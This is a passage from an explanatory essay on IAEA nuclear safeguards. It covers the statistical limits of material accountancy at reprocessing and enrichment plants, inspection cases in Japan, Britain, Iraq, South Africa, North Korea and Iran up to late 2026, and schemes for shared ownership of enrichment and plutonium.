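where *E* is the smallest loss that the accounts can be expected to reveal, with 95 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms. With one stock check a year it came to 246 kilograms, or more than thirty significant quantities.

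Lyman describes this as the amount that would have to go missing before inspectors could be 95 per cent certain of a diversion. That description slightly overstates the problem, because the alarm would go off at about 123 kilograms. The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for losses of other sizes.

| Plutonium missing after a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
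| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 28% |
| 123 kg | about 15 | 50% |
| 246 kg | about 31 | 95% |

If one significant quantity, a bomb's worth of material, is missing from such a plant, the yearly balance is barely more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing is missing.

Lyman argues that the agency should accept more false alarms, as passengers have at airports since the attacks of September 2001. This would help at the small fuel factory but achieve little at a large reprocessing plant, where raising the false alarm rate to 20 per cent would raise the chance of catching an 8-kilogram loss only to 23 per cent. The comparison with airports is also weak, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of a passenger's time but may force a plant to shut down while inspectors investigate.

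Better instruments would help more, but to find 8 kilograms in 7,500 from a yearly balance, the error would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. The agency set its 1 per cent standard in the 1970s, based on the plants of the time, and was still using it in 2022. A good modern plant may do better, and Benjamin Cipiti of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the measurements at existing plants as having low uncertainty. The uncertainty is low as a percentage, but so much plutonium passes through that even at 0.3 per cent the detectable loss would be about 74 kilograms, or nine significant quantities.

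The agency knew it could not meet its goal at these plants. According to Lyman, it used to judge its accounting against a looser target based on *E*, called the accountancy verification goal. The agency left the term out of its 1991 inspection criteria and its 2001 glossary. Lyman suspects that dropping it hid an embarrassment. Others saw a move towards a stricter standard, though the instruments had not improved.

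Enrichment plants have smaller percentage errors and larger flows. A plant that takes in 7,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year receives about 49 tonnes of uranium-235, and an error of 0.2 per cent is about 98 kilograms. The detectable loss is then some 320 kilograms, or four significant quantities of low-enriched uranium. This is much less alarming than the plutonium figure, because the uranium would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb. The greater worry is that the plant might be enriching uranium further than its owner has declared, and inspectors need to see the machines to check for that.

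### Shortfalls that took years to explain

Lyman collected cases that show how long it can take to resolve a disagreement between the books and the measurements. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, powder had been sticking to the inside of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it, since soon after the plant opened in 1988. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator had built a system with Los Alamos National Laboratory to measure the powder in place, but the result was uncertain by about 15 per cent, so even if all 69 kilograms were in the glove boxes, the agency could not rule out that 8 kilograms were missing. The agency asked the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused. It agreed to shut the plant only after an American campaign group made the discrepancy public that year. In November 1996, after spending $100 million on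 cleaning and new equipment, the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

The same site had scrap containing 100 to 150 kilograms of plutonium, some of it so impure that instruments could measure it only to within 10 to 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect in 150 kilograms was more than six significant quantities. The agency wanted the operator to purify the scrap so that laboratories could analyse it properly. In 1998 it announced a five-year programme to do so.

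In January 2003 Japan admitted that since 1977 its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the reactors were thought to have sent. A few months later it explained most of the gap: 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste, 12 had stayed in the metal tubes that held the fuel, and 29 had decayed into americium. That left 59 kilograms. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the figures for waste so precisely. The 206 kilograms were nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant had processed, so the remaining 59 were a little under 1 per cent, about what measurement error alone could produce. But 59 kilograms is also seven significant quantities, and the accounts could not show whether the gap was measurement error or missing plutonium.

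The most informative case involved a real loss of material at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, England. A pipe leading to a measuring tank leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed chamber. The fuel contained an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, or more than twenty significant quantities. The plant's accountants noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and staff confirmed it about a month later. The accountants did better than the safety instruments, several of which were not working. But eight months is longer than the detection goal, which is one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium in used fuel. Euratom had access to the operator's data but apparently did not raise the alarm any sooner.

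Four years earlier, Euratom officials and the operator, BNFL, had told an agency symposium that a system of near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" at Thorp. After the leak, BNFL said that its accounts had never been meant to track material that quickly.

None of these cases involved a proven diversion. They were failures of measurement in countries that had no apparent reason to deceive the inspectors, and the plants in Japan were cooperating with the agency. A government that wanted to delay an inquiry would presumably take longer to answer questions.

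### More frequent balances, cameras and resident inspectors

The obvious remedy is to balance the accounts more often, since less plutonium passes through the plant in a shorter period. If the 800-tonne plant did this every month, each balance would cover about 620 kilograms of plutonium, and the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 20 kilograms. With weekly balances it would be about 5 kilograms, less than a significant quantity. Miller reached the same conclusion about sudden losses.

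Emptying and cleaning a large plant to measure everything takes about a week, so operators cannot do it every week. Cipiti points out that they dislike these clean-outs because production stops, and that a clean-out may come months after a loss. Near-real-time accounting avoids clean-outs by estimating how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes while the plant runs. The error in that estimate enters every balance, so the 5-kilogram figure is a best case.

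The other difficulty is a loss spread over a long time. Eight kilograms over a year is about 150 grams a week, far below the weekly error of 1.4 kilograms. The agency can add up the weekly results, but the errors add up too. If the errors were purely random, many would cancel, and the detectable loss over a year would be about 34 kilograms. If they were purely systematic, none would cancel, and the detectable loss would be back at 246 kilograms. Errors in real plants fall somewhere between, so frequent balances help a great deal with sudden losses but less with slow ones.

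Hopes were higher in 1981, when Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues reported from Tokai, in *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system*, that initial results indicated the method would meet the agency's goals for both quantity and time. The agency began using it much later, as a supplement to its other checks. *25 years of NRTA as an IAEA Safeguards tool* dates its introduction at Japanese plutonium fuel plants to the mid-1990s and explains that inspectors first needed computers that could do the calculations on site. Richet (2014), in *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, gives 1999 as the date for the Tokai factory that had lost track of the 69 kilograms. Richet, who worked for the agency, also wrote that standard accounting at the four large plutonium plants on that site "would not be sufficient" for high confidence in timely detection.

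Cameras and seals supplement the accounting because they can show that nobody opened a container or used a door that should have stayed shut. A small shortfall is less worrying if the cameras recorded nothing unusual. The agency can calculate the chance that its accounting will detect a loss, but it has no comparable figure for a camera, so it cannot combine the two into one probability for the whole plant. The claim that cameras make up for a 75-kilogram error may be sound, but it is a judgement that nobody can check with the formulas above.

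Surprise visits have worked well at fuel factories. The operator sends the agency a running record of the plant's activity, and inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates to check it. Because the operator must submit the record before knowing whether inspectors will come, a few visits can test a whole year's records. At centrifuge plants that enrich uranium to 5 per cent or less, inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, look at the equipment and take samples. The agency designed these visits to show whether a plant is enriching further than declared while protecting the owner's technical secrets.

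For plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the 1972 model agreement allows continuous inspection. Inspectors may live near the plant and watch the main operations in person or partly through instruments. Japan's plans for Rokkasho are the most ambitious attempt to combine these measures. According to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, talks with the agency started in 1988, when no model for so large a plant existed, and an international forum spent four years working out recommendations. To save money and space, inspectors take signals from the operator's own instruments and authenticate them to check that nobody has altered them. They also share a laboratory with the operator, which Lyman considers a weakness because it creates an opportunity for tampering.

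Members of the team that designed the Rokkasho system called open cooperation between the agency, the government and the operator the most important reason for its success. Lyman concludes that the system might fail in a country that did not cooperate, which is where inspection matters most. He found no report claiming that the plant would meet the agency's detection goals. The system has also had little chance to be tested in full operation. *Japan's Efforts to Stockpile yet more Weapon-Usable Plutonium Suffers Setback* (2023), by the American campaign group SRS Watch, reports that the operator postponed completion again in December 2022, with the plant about 25 years behind schedule.

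The remedies have not satisfied outside critics. *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), a press release from NPPP, a research project at the University of Texas, announced a study which found that enough material for many bombs could still leave a fuel plant without the agency confidently detecting the loss in time. Lyman wants no tolerance for diversion. No measuring system could meet that standard, so in practice he is arguing for closing the plants.

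### Were the consultants of 1946 right?

Barnard and colleagues concluded in 1946 that inspection could not make national enrichment and reprocessing plants safe. The arithmetic supports that conclusion for reprocessing. At a storage facility, however, inspectors using seals and random sampling can reach as much confidence as their time allows.

Their main argument, however, was about national rivalry rather than measurement. *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?* describes countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants as "within arm's reach" of nuclear weapons. If such a country already has separated plutonium and finished workshops, even an immediate alarm would leave other governments only a few weeks to respond.

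Ownership would not have solved the accounting problem either. An international authority running an 800-tonne plant would weigh the same solutions with the same instruments, so its books would be uncertain by the same 75 kilograms. But it would have its own staff at the controls every day. A host government that wanted the plutonium would probably have to seize the plant openly, which would give other countries the warning the consultants were counting on.

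## Finding undeclared programmes and responding to violations

Material accountancy starts from a list that the government supplies, so an inspector who checks material against that list, however carefully, learns nothing about a plant the government left off it. In 1990 inspectors in Iraq found all the declared material in place while the government was secretly building an enrichment industry, partly on the site they were visiting.

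### How Iraq passed inspection

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s its declared nuclear industry was small, with research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and a few dozen kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel from France and the Soviet Union. Israel bombed the largest reactor, Osirak, in 1981 before it started up. IAEA inspectors came about twice a year to check the fuel at agreed strategic points. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they checked again and found no fuel missing.

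In other buildings at Tuwaitha, which routine inspections did not cover, Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation, a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. Uranium atoms are given an electric charge and sent through a strong magnetic field, which bends their paths. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a curve about 0.6 per cent tighter than the others, so they land in a different collector. The magnets are huge and use so much power that the United States stopped making bomb uranium this way soon after the war. Foreign experts were not looking for the method, and Iraq could make many of the parts itself. It built production plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, worked on centrifuges with help from German engineers, and set up a centre for bomb design at Al Atheer.

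The Security Council's April 1991 ceasefire terms let the agency's inspectors, working with a UN commission, go anywhere in Iraq. In late June a team acting on American intelligence reached a military base near Fallujah and photographed trucks driving off with the magnets, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July. On 18 July the Board of Governors found Iraq in non-compliance, the first such finding against any country. The agency later concluded that Iraq had made no more than a few grams of weapon-grade uranium. Estimates of how long Iraq would have needed to build a bomb ranged from about one year to several.

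The declared fuel had also been at risk. After the head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected in 1995, the government admitted that in the autumn of 1990 it had started a crash programme to extract the uranium from the safeguarded fuel for a single bomb. The war stopped the work. An accurate count of the fuel in November would have given little protection if the next count was not due for six months.

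The 1972 model agreement entitled the agency to check that a country had declared everything, and it could have used special inspections to do so. In practice, it had checked only what governments declared. It had no information pointing to Tarmiya, and its members had never encouraged it to look. American intelligence also missed much of the programme. After the war, inspectors found far more nuclear sites than the coalition's planners had on their target lists when the bombing began.

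### What the agency added

Environmental sampling came directly out of the work in Iraq. An inspector wipes a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory looks for single particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their composition. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, yet it can show that someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Enrichment plants leak a little, and the particles are very hard to clean away. But an inspector cannot tell from a particle how much material passed through a building, and the particle may have arrived on second-hand equipment. Iran gave that explanation for highly enriched particles found on its centrifuges in 2003, and the agency traced many of the particles to parts from Pakistan.

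The agency also began to use satellite images, at first from governments and later from commercial companies. They show construction, traffic and damage, but not what is inside buildings. From 1991 it became more willing to use intelligence from member states, which can direct it to places it would not have thought to visit. But a government may pass on false information. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq two weeks later and found no such programme.

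Most of the new legal rights are in the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Board approved in May 1997. A country that brings it into force must declare far more of its nuclear work, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make centrifuge parts, every building on a nuclear site, and trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working, and they can take samples. The government may shield commercial and military secrets during a visit. The agency may not search the country at random, since it normally needs a question or an inconsistency to resolve before it can visit a place outside declared sites.

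The Protocol would probably have worked at Tuwaitha, because an inspector could have asked to see the building next door. Tarmiya is a harder case, because Iraq would have left the plant out of its declaration and the agency would still have needed a satellite image or a tip to know where to go. The Protocol has also prompted governments to volunteer information. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium.

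By the end of 2024 the Protocol was in force in more than 140 states. It is voluntary, and some countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, had not joined. Where a country has both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol, the agency can eventually conclude that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It has done so for a little over half of these countries. Elsewhere it can vouch only for the material the government has declared. According to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026), Grossi, the current Director General, told the Security Council in October 2026 that his inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and had drawn one of these two conclusions for 179 states.

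### South Africa: checking a past programme with the owner's help

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, each containing about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the agency a list of its nuclear material that autumn. By then it had dismantled the bombs, and the list did not mention them. President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993 that they had existed.

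To check whether the list was complete, the inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium a pilot plant near Pretoria had made between 1978 and 1990. A material balance for an enrichment plant must include the leftover uranium, called tails, which is far bulkier than the product. In a hypothetical plant with 400 tonnes of tails, an error of a hundredth of a percentage point in their uranium-235 content comes to 40 kilograms of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity. The balance alone therefore could not show whether the list was complete.

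South Africa let the inspectors see the plant's daily operating records, talk to former staff and visit the places they asked for, including military sites. The inspectors compared the plant's recorded stoppages and power use with its claimed output, checked the accounts of the dismantling, and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. In 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign that the list was incomplete. This did not prove that the list was complete, but few inspectors have had such good conditions. They had them because the government had given up its bombs and wanted other countries to believe it.

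### From the inspectors' report to the Security Council

If a government does not cooperate, Article XII.C of the Statute allows the Board to act on the inspectors' findings. If the Board decides that these findings amount to non-compliance, it must report the country to the Security Council.

The Board of Governors decides by a simple majority of those voting whether a country has committed a violation and when to report it to the Security Council, and no country has a veto. The Board took four months to report Iran in 2005 and 2006, and fifteen months in 2025 and 2026. Governors delayed partly to leave room for negotiations, since the threat of a referral may give them more leverage than the referral itself. Once the Security Council receives a report, it can impose sanctions or authorise force, but only if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and no permanent member uses its veto.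 Baruch had wanted to remove the veto in such cases.

| Date | Board's decision | For–against–abstaining | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1993 | North Korea in non-compliance and referred | 28–2–4 | Asked it to reconsider leaving the treaty |
| 12 February 2003 | North Korea referred again | 31–0–2 | Passed no resolution on it before the 2006 tests |
| 24 September 2005 | Iran in non-compliance | 22–1–12 | Nothing to consider yet |
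| 4 February 2006 | Iran referred | 27–3–5 | Demanded a halt to enrichment; sanctions from December |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran in non-compliance | 19–3–11 | Nothing to consider yet |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran told to account for its uranium | 21–3–10 | Nothing to consider yet |
| 9 September 2026 | Iran referred | 23–3–8 | Heard a briefing on 27 October |

### North Korea, 1992–2006

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its first declaration, it said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor in a single operation in 1990.

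Inspectors took wipe samples at the reprocessing plant, and laboratories used them to date the work. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then works as a clock. After *t* years:

americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after separation, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated its plutonium in one operation, all the samples should have given about the same age. They gave several ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The composition of the plutonium also did not match that of the waste North Korea had shown inspectors. So there was probably more plutonium than North Korea had declared, though the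 samples could not show how much. American intelligence estimated that there was enough for one or two bombs.

The composition and volume of the missing waste would have let the agency estimate how much plutonium North Korea had separated. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of two sites where the agency suspected North Korea was hiding waste, and the Board saw American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the treaty. Within three weeks the Board referred the case to the Security Council, with China and Libya voting against. The Council passed a mild resolution in May, with China abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

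In the spring of 1994 more evidence was lost when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor so quickly that inspectors could not select and set aside the ones they needed. Measurements on those rods might have shown whether the reactor had held an earlier load of fuel. Together, the 8,000 rods contained perhaps 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. That October the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and supply fuel oil if North Korea froze its plutonium plants, and inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the freeze. The agreement put off a full account of past production until the new reactors were well advanced.

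The agreement collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The Board referred the matter to the Council again in February. North Korea reprocessed the rods and on 9 October 2006 tested a bomb with a yield of less than a kiloton. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than thirteen years after the Board's first referral.

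### Iran, 2002–2025

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors who reached Natanz the following February found a pilot centrifuge plant and large underground halls for a bigger one. Keeping the construction secret did not necessarily break a rule, because the original rule on new plants required a country to submit the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The agency had rewritten the rule after Iraq to require notice of the decision to build, but Iran was late to accept the change. Iran had, however, clearly violated its safeguards agreement by failing to tell the agency that it had imported uranium and used it to test centrifuges.

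Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran while the Board held back its finding until September 2005. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2006, the month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council. The Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, most of which imposed sanctions. Iran kept adding centrifuges and had installed about 19,000 by 2013.

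The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, and let inspectors monitor the workshops that made centrifuges. Iran also resumed applying the Protocol. The Council suspended its sanctions on terms that prevented any permanent member from blocking their return. If a party to the agreement complained, the sanctions would come back unless the Council voted to continue the suspension, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

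The agency reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and from the middle of 2019 Iran gradually exceeded those limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Protocol and the rule on new plants, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. In April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. At that level, by the usual measure of separation work, about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapon grade is done.

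The Board's finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025 was about older activities. Since 2019 the agency had been asking Iran to explain uranium particles found at undeclared sites, and it never received answers it considered credible. The Board also found, under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

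Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day. Iran had told the agency on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the attack began. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, including Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

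### The attacks of 2026 and what inspectors can see

Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on procedures for inspectors to return to the plants. Eighteen days later the old sanctions came back, because Britain, France and Germany had triggered the arrangement in the 2015 agreement for restoring them. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against it. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused because of the attacks. Grossi attended two rounds of American–Iranian talks in Geneva that month. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

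The new strikes damaged the entrances to the main plant at Natanz and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in June, but Iran then gave them no access to any nuclear facility before the September report, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They went back to Bushehr later in September. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

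| Item | What the agency knows |
|---|---|
| Bushehr power reactor | Inspectors are visiting |
| 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% | Not verified since June 2025; the amount left and its location are uncertain |
| 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium gas | The same |
| Fordow and Natanz enrichment plants | Satellite images only |
| New Isfahan enrichment plant | Exact location, condition and contents unknown |
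| Centrifuges | No workshop visits since February 2021 |
| Research reactors and laboratories that the June 2025 attacks missed | No recent access |

The 440.9 kilograms contain up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. Before the attacks, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and the rest was estimated from operating records. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms, or nearly five significant quantities, remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency bases this on where the material was before the bombing and on pictures of the tunnel entrances. Its goal is to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within one month, but by November 2026 it had gone seventeen months without checking.

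Remote monitoring gives some assurance. Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that it had shown no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed plants, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. But satellites could miss a small underground centrifuge hall, and the new plant at Isfahan could be one. In its report of 13 November, the agency called the plant a growing concern, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

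In June 2026 the Board demanded a full account of the uranium. Its resolution, published under the same title as Grossi's June report, left open the "timing and content" of the referral. The Board made the referral on 9 September, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. Iran's foreign ministry denied any non-compliance and blamed the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). This response addresses the complaint about access since June 2025 but not the original finding, which the Board made before the attacks began.

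Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the panel of experts that monitors the restored sanctions. They hold that the sanctions expired in October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the vote was 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions, and that the sanctions committee had no chairman and could not work. On 27 October the Council split exactly the same way over whether to hear Grossi, but the motion passed because the veto does not apply to the agenda. The arrangement in the 2015 agreement restored the sanctions on paper without Russian or Chinese consent, but it could not make the two countries help enforce them.

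Neither side had moved by late November. At the Board on 19 November, the Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, and had recalled resolutions calling such attacks a violation of international law, but Iran wanted the agency to condemn the attackers, two of its own members. Iran's complaint still has some force, because it had admitted inspectors to Natanz and Fordow and lost both plants anyway, and other governments deciding whether to open a sensitive plant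 will have noticed.

### Did the agency fail, or did governments?

Defenders of the agency say that it detected the violations and governments failed to act on them. North Korea is their best example. A few wipe samples showed within months that its declaration was false, Blix requested the appropriate inspection, and the Board promptly referred the country to the UN Security Council. The agency also warned governments about Iran's declared stock, reporting its quantities and its rise to 60 per cent enrichment every quarter.

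The defence is weaker for secret plants. The agency missed Iraq's before 1991. It also missed Libya's centrifuge programme, which Libya gave up in 2003 after American and British intelligence had uncovered it, and a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. Exiles revealed Iran's plant at Natanz. In North Korea, unlike these cases, the agency's own measurements provided the first firm evidence. None of the five countries was applying the Additional Protocol when it hid the work, so these cases are weak evidence of how well the Protocol would work against a determined cheat.

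Governments did act in both North Korea and Iran. The freeze in North Korea kept 8,000 spent fuel rods out of a reprocessing plant for eight years, and the 2015 agreement cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. Both arrangements let the agency inspect more than it could have demanded on its own, and both ended through political decisions in which inspectors had no part. Sanctions were slow, and great-power rivalry has made them harder to apply. The analyst Ali Vaez called Iran's 2026 referral to the UN Security Council "an exercise in futility" because he expected Russia and China to block anything that followed (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

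The other verdict is that an agency with no power over the plants could only report. This fits what happened in both countries once they stopped cooperating. North Korea expelled the inspectors, Iran ended their access to its workshops, and the Board could then only pass another resolution. Under the consultants' plan of 1946, the plant at Natanz would have been a violation in itself, so the two-decade argument over what Iran intended to do with the uranium would have been unnecessary.

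International ownership would have helped most with Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Engineers working for an international authority at Natanz would not have enriched to that level on a government's orders, so Iran would have had to seize the plant to do it. Ownership would have helped much less with Tarmiya or the new plant at Isfahan, because the authority would still have had to find plants it did not own. After a seizure, the authority would have taken its case to the same Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

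## Returning to shared ownership for enrichment and plutonium

Inspection gives the least protection at enrichment and reprocessing plants, where material accounting can miss large losses and a government may be only weeks from a weapon. Since the 1950s, governments have therefore tried several times to put these plants or their products under common ownership, while leaving the rest of the nuclear industry to individual states.

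| Scheme | What the partners shared | Owner or keeper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom, 1957 | Civilian fissile material in member countries | The European atomic energy community | Still in force, but the users control the material |
| Urenco, 1970 | Centrifuge enrichment plants | British, Dutch and German shareholders | Still enriching uranium; its designs leaked to Pakistan |
| Eurodif, 1973 | One enrichment plant in France | Shareholders from five countries | Closed in 2012; France had built a new plant |
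| International plutonium storage, 1978–82 | Surplus separated plutonium | The IAEA, as keeper | No agreement |
| IAEA fuel bank, 2019 | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan | The IAEA | Fully stocked, for use as a last resort |
| Regional consortium for Iran, 2025–26 | Enrichment for several countries | Iran and its neighbours | No agreement by the end of October 2026 |

### Euratom: the owner that does not hold the material

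When six West European governments negotiated Euratom between 1955 and 1957, France wanted the new body to own all fissile material and be its only supplier, arguing that this would ensure equal access and effective control. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France mainly wanted to keep West Germany from developing an independent nuclear industry and to secure cheap material for its own plants. In December 1956 it asked for ten years of preferential supplies. West Germany resisted, and in February 1957 the six agreed to common ownership of only "special" fissile material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium but not natural uranium.

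Article 86 of the Euratom treaty makes this material the Community's property, but Article 87 gives member states and companies an unlimited right to use and consume whatever they have lawfully acquired. Under Article 52 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community's supply agency has a right of option on uranium and fissile material produced in member countries. None of these provisions puts Euratom's staff in charge of a plant or a store.

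A British case shows how little the title meant in practice. In 1993 Lord Jenkins of Putney asked in the UK Parliament whether the plutonium at Sellafield belonged to the Community. The government cited Article 86, which gives the Community ownership of all such material that a member state or company produces or imports, provided that Euratom's safeguards apply to it. On that wording, Euratom owned the plutonium that later leaked inside the Thorp plant there, but ownership apparently gave it no earlier warning of the loss. Material set aside for defence is exempt from the safeguards and so from common ownership, and France, which had pressed hardest for common ownership, tested its first bomb in 1960.

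### Two companies that enriched uranium together

Urenco and Eurodif came closer to the ownership model, because the partners owned enrichment plants. The IAEA expert group report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) treats them as the two ready-made precedents for a shared plant, but notes that neither was set up mainly to stop the spread of weapons.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco under the Treaty of Almelo because none of them could develop centrifuges at a competitive cost for its own market alone. Managers ran the business under the supervision of a joint committee of the three countries, and sales to other countries needed the consent of all three governments. The arrangement also eased a political problem, because an enrichment plant on German soil was sensitive in the early 1970s. The first German-owned capacity went into a joint Dutch–German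 plant in the Netherlands with an international staff.

The partners found it hard to stay equal. Each had already spent heavily on its own centrifuge, and in 1974 they agreed to keep developing them separately. They had meant to invest equally in every plant, but by the mid-1970s the host country was paying two-thirds, and later 90 per cent. After that, they brought all the plants back under single ownership.

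Eurodif had five partners (Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain) and one plant, at Tricastin in France. Each partner received enriched uranium in proportion to its investment. The plant used porous barriers to separate lighter gas molecules from heavier ones. Only France held this technology, so the other four partners were in effect customers who owned shares.

Eurodif's shareholders were also obliged to buy their share of its enriched uranium. Italy had committed to 23 per cent, and tried to change the terms when its reactor programme slowed. Iran dropped most of its nuclear plans after the 1979 revolution and fought with France over its investment until 1991. It recovered most of the money, but Iranian officials have cited the dispute ever since as a reason not to rely on foreign fuel.

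### The plans for plutonium

India's 1974 test and the oil crisis made plutonium the main concern. Governments expected many new reactors and reprocessing plants to serve them. In a first study, from 1975 to 1977, the IAEA looked at regional centres where several countries would share one reprocessing plant. It found the idea technically sound but warned that the host country might obstruct its partners and that the technology might spread.

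The Carter administration, which had put off commercial reprocessing at home, pressed for a broader study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation of 1977–80. It concluded that no fuel cycle was inherently safer than the others, and that technical measures could not make up for weaknesses in the non-proliferation system. One working group thought that a multinational plant would be easier to safeguard and harder to misuse. Another, on reprocessing, expected countries to buy reprocessing abroad at first and build their own plants as their programmes grew, and saw little demand for an international nuclear fuel authority.

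A separate group of experts met from 1978 to 1982 to work out how to apply the clause of the 1956 Statute that lets the IAEA require countries to deposit surplus plutonium with it. The group ended with three rival approaches and no consensus. Any version had to settle who decides how much plutonium a country needs. If the country decides, it will deposit only what it is willing to leave there, and the IAEA must return it on request. If the IAEA decides, it can withhold a country's fuel, as India had feared in 1956.

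An IAEA committee on assurances of supply then met from 1980 to 1987, also without result. Looking back on all these efforts, the IAEA expert group mainly blamed the failure to agree on what a country must promise before it could take part.

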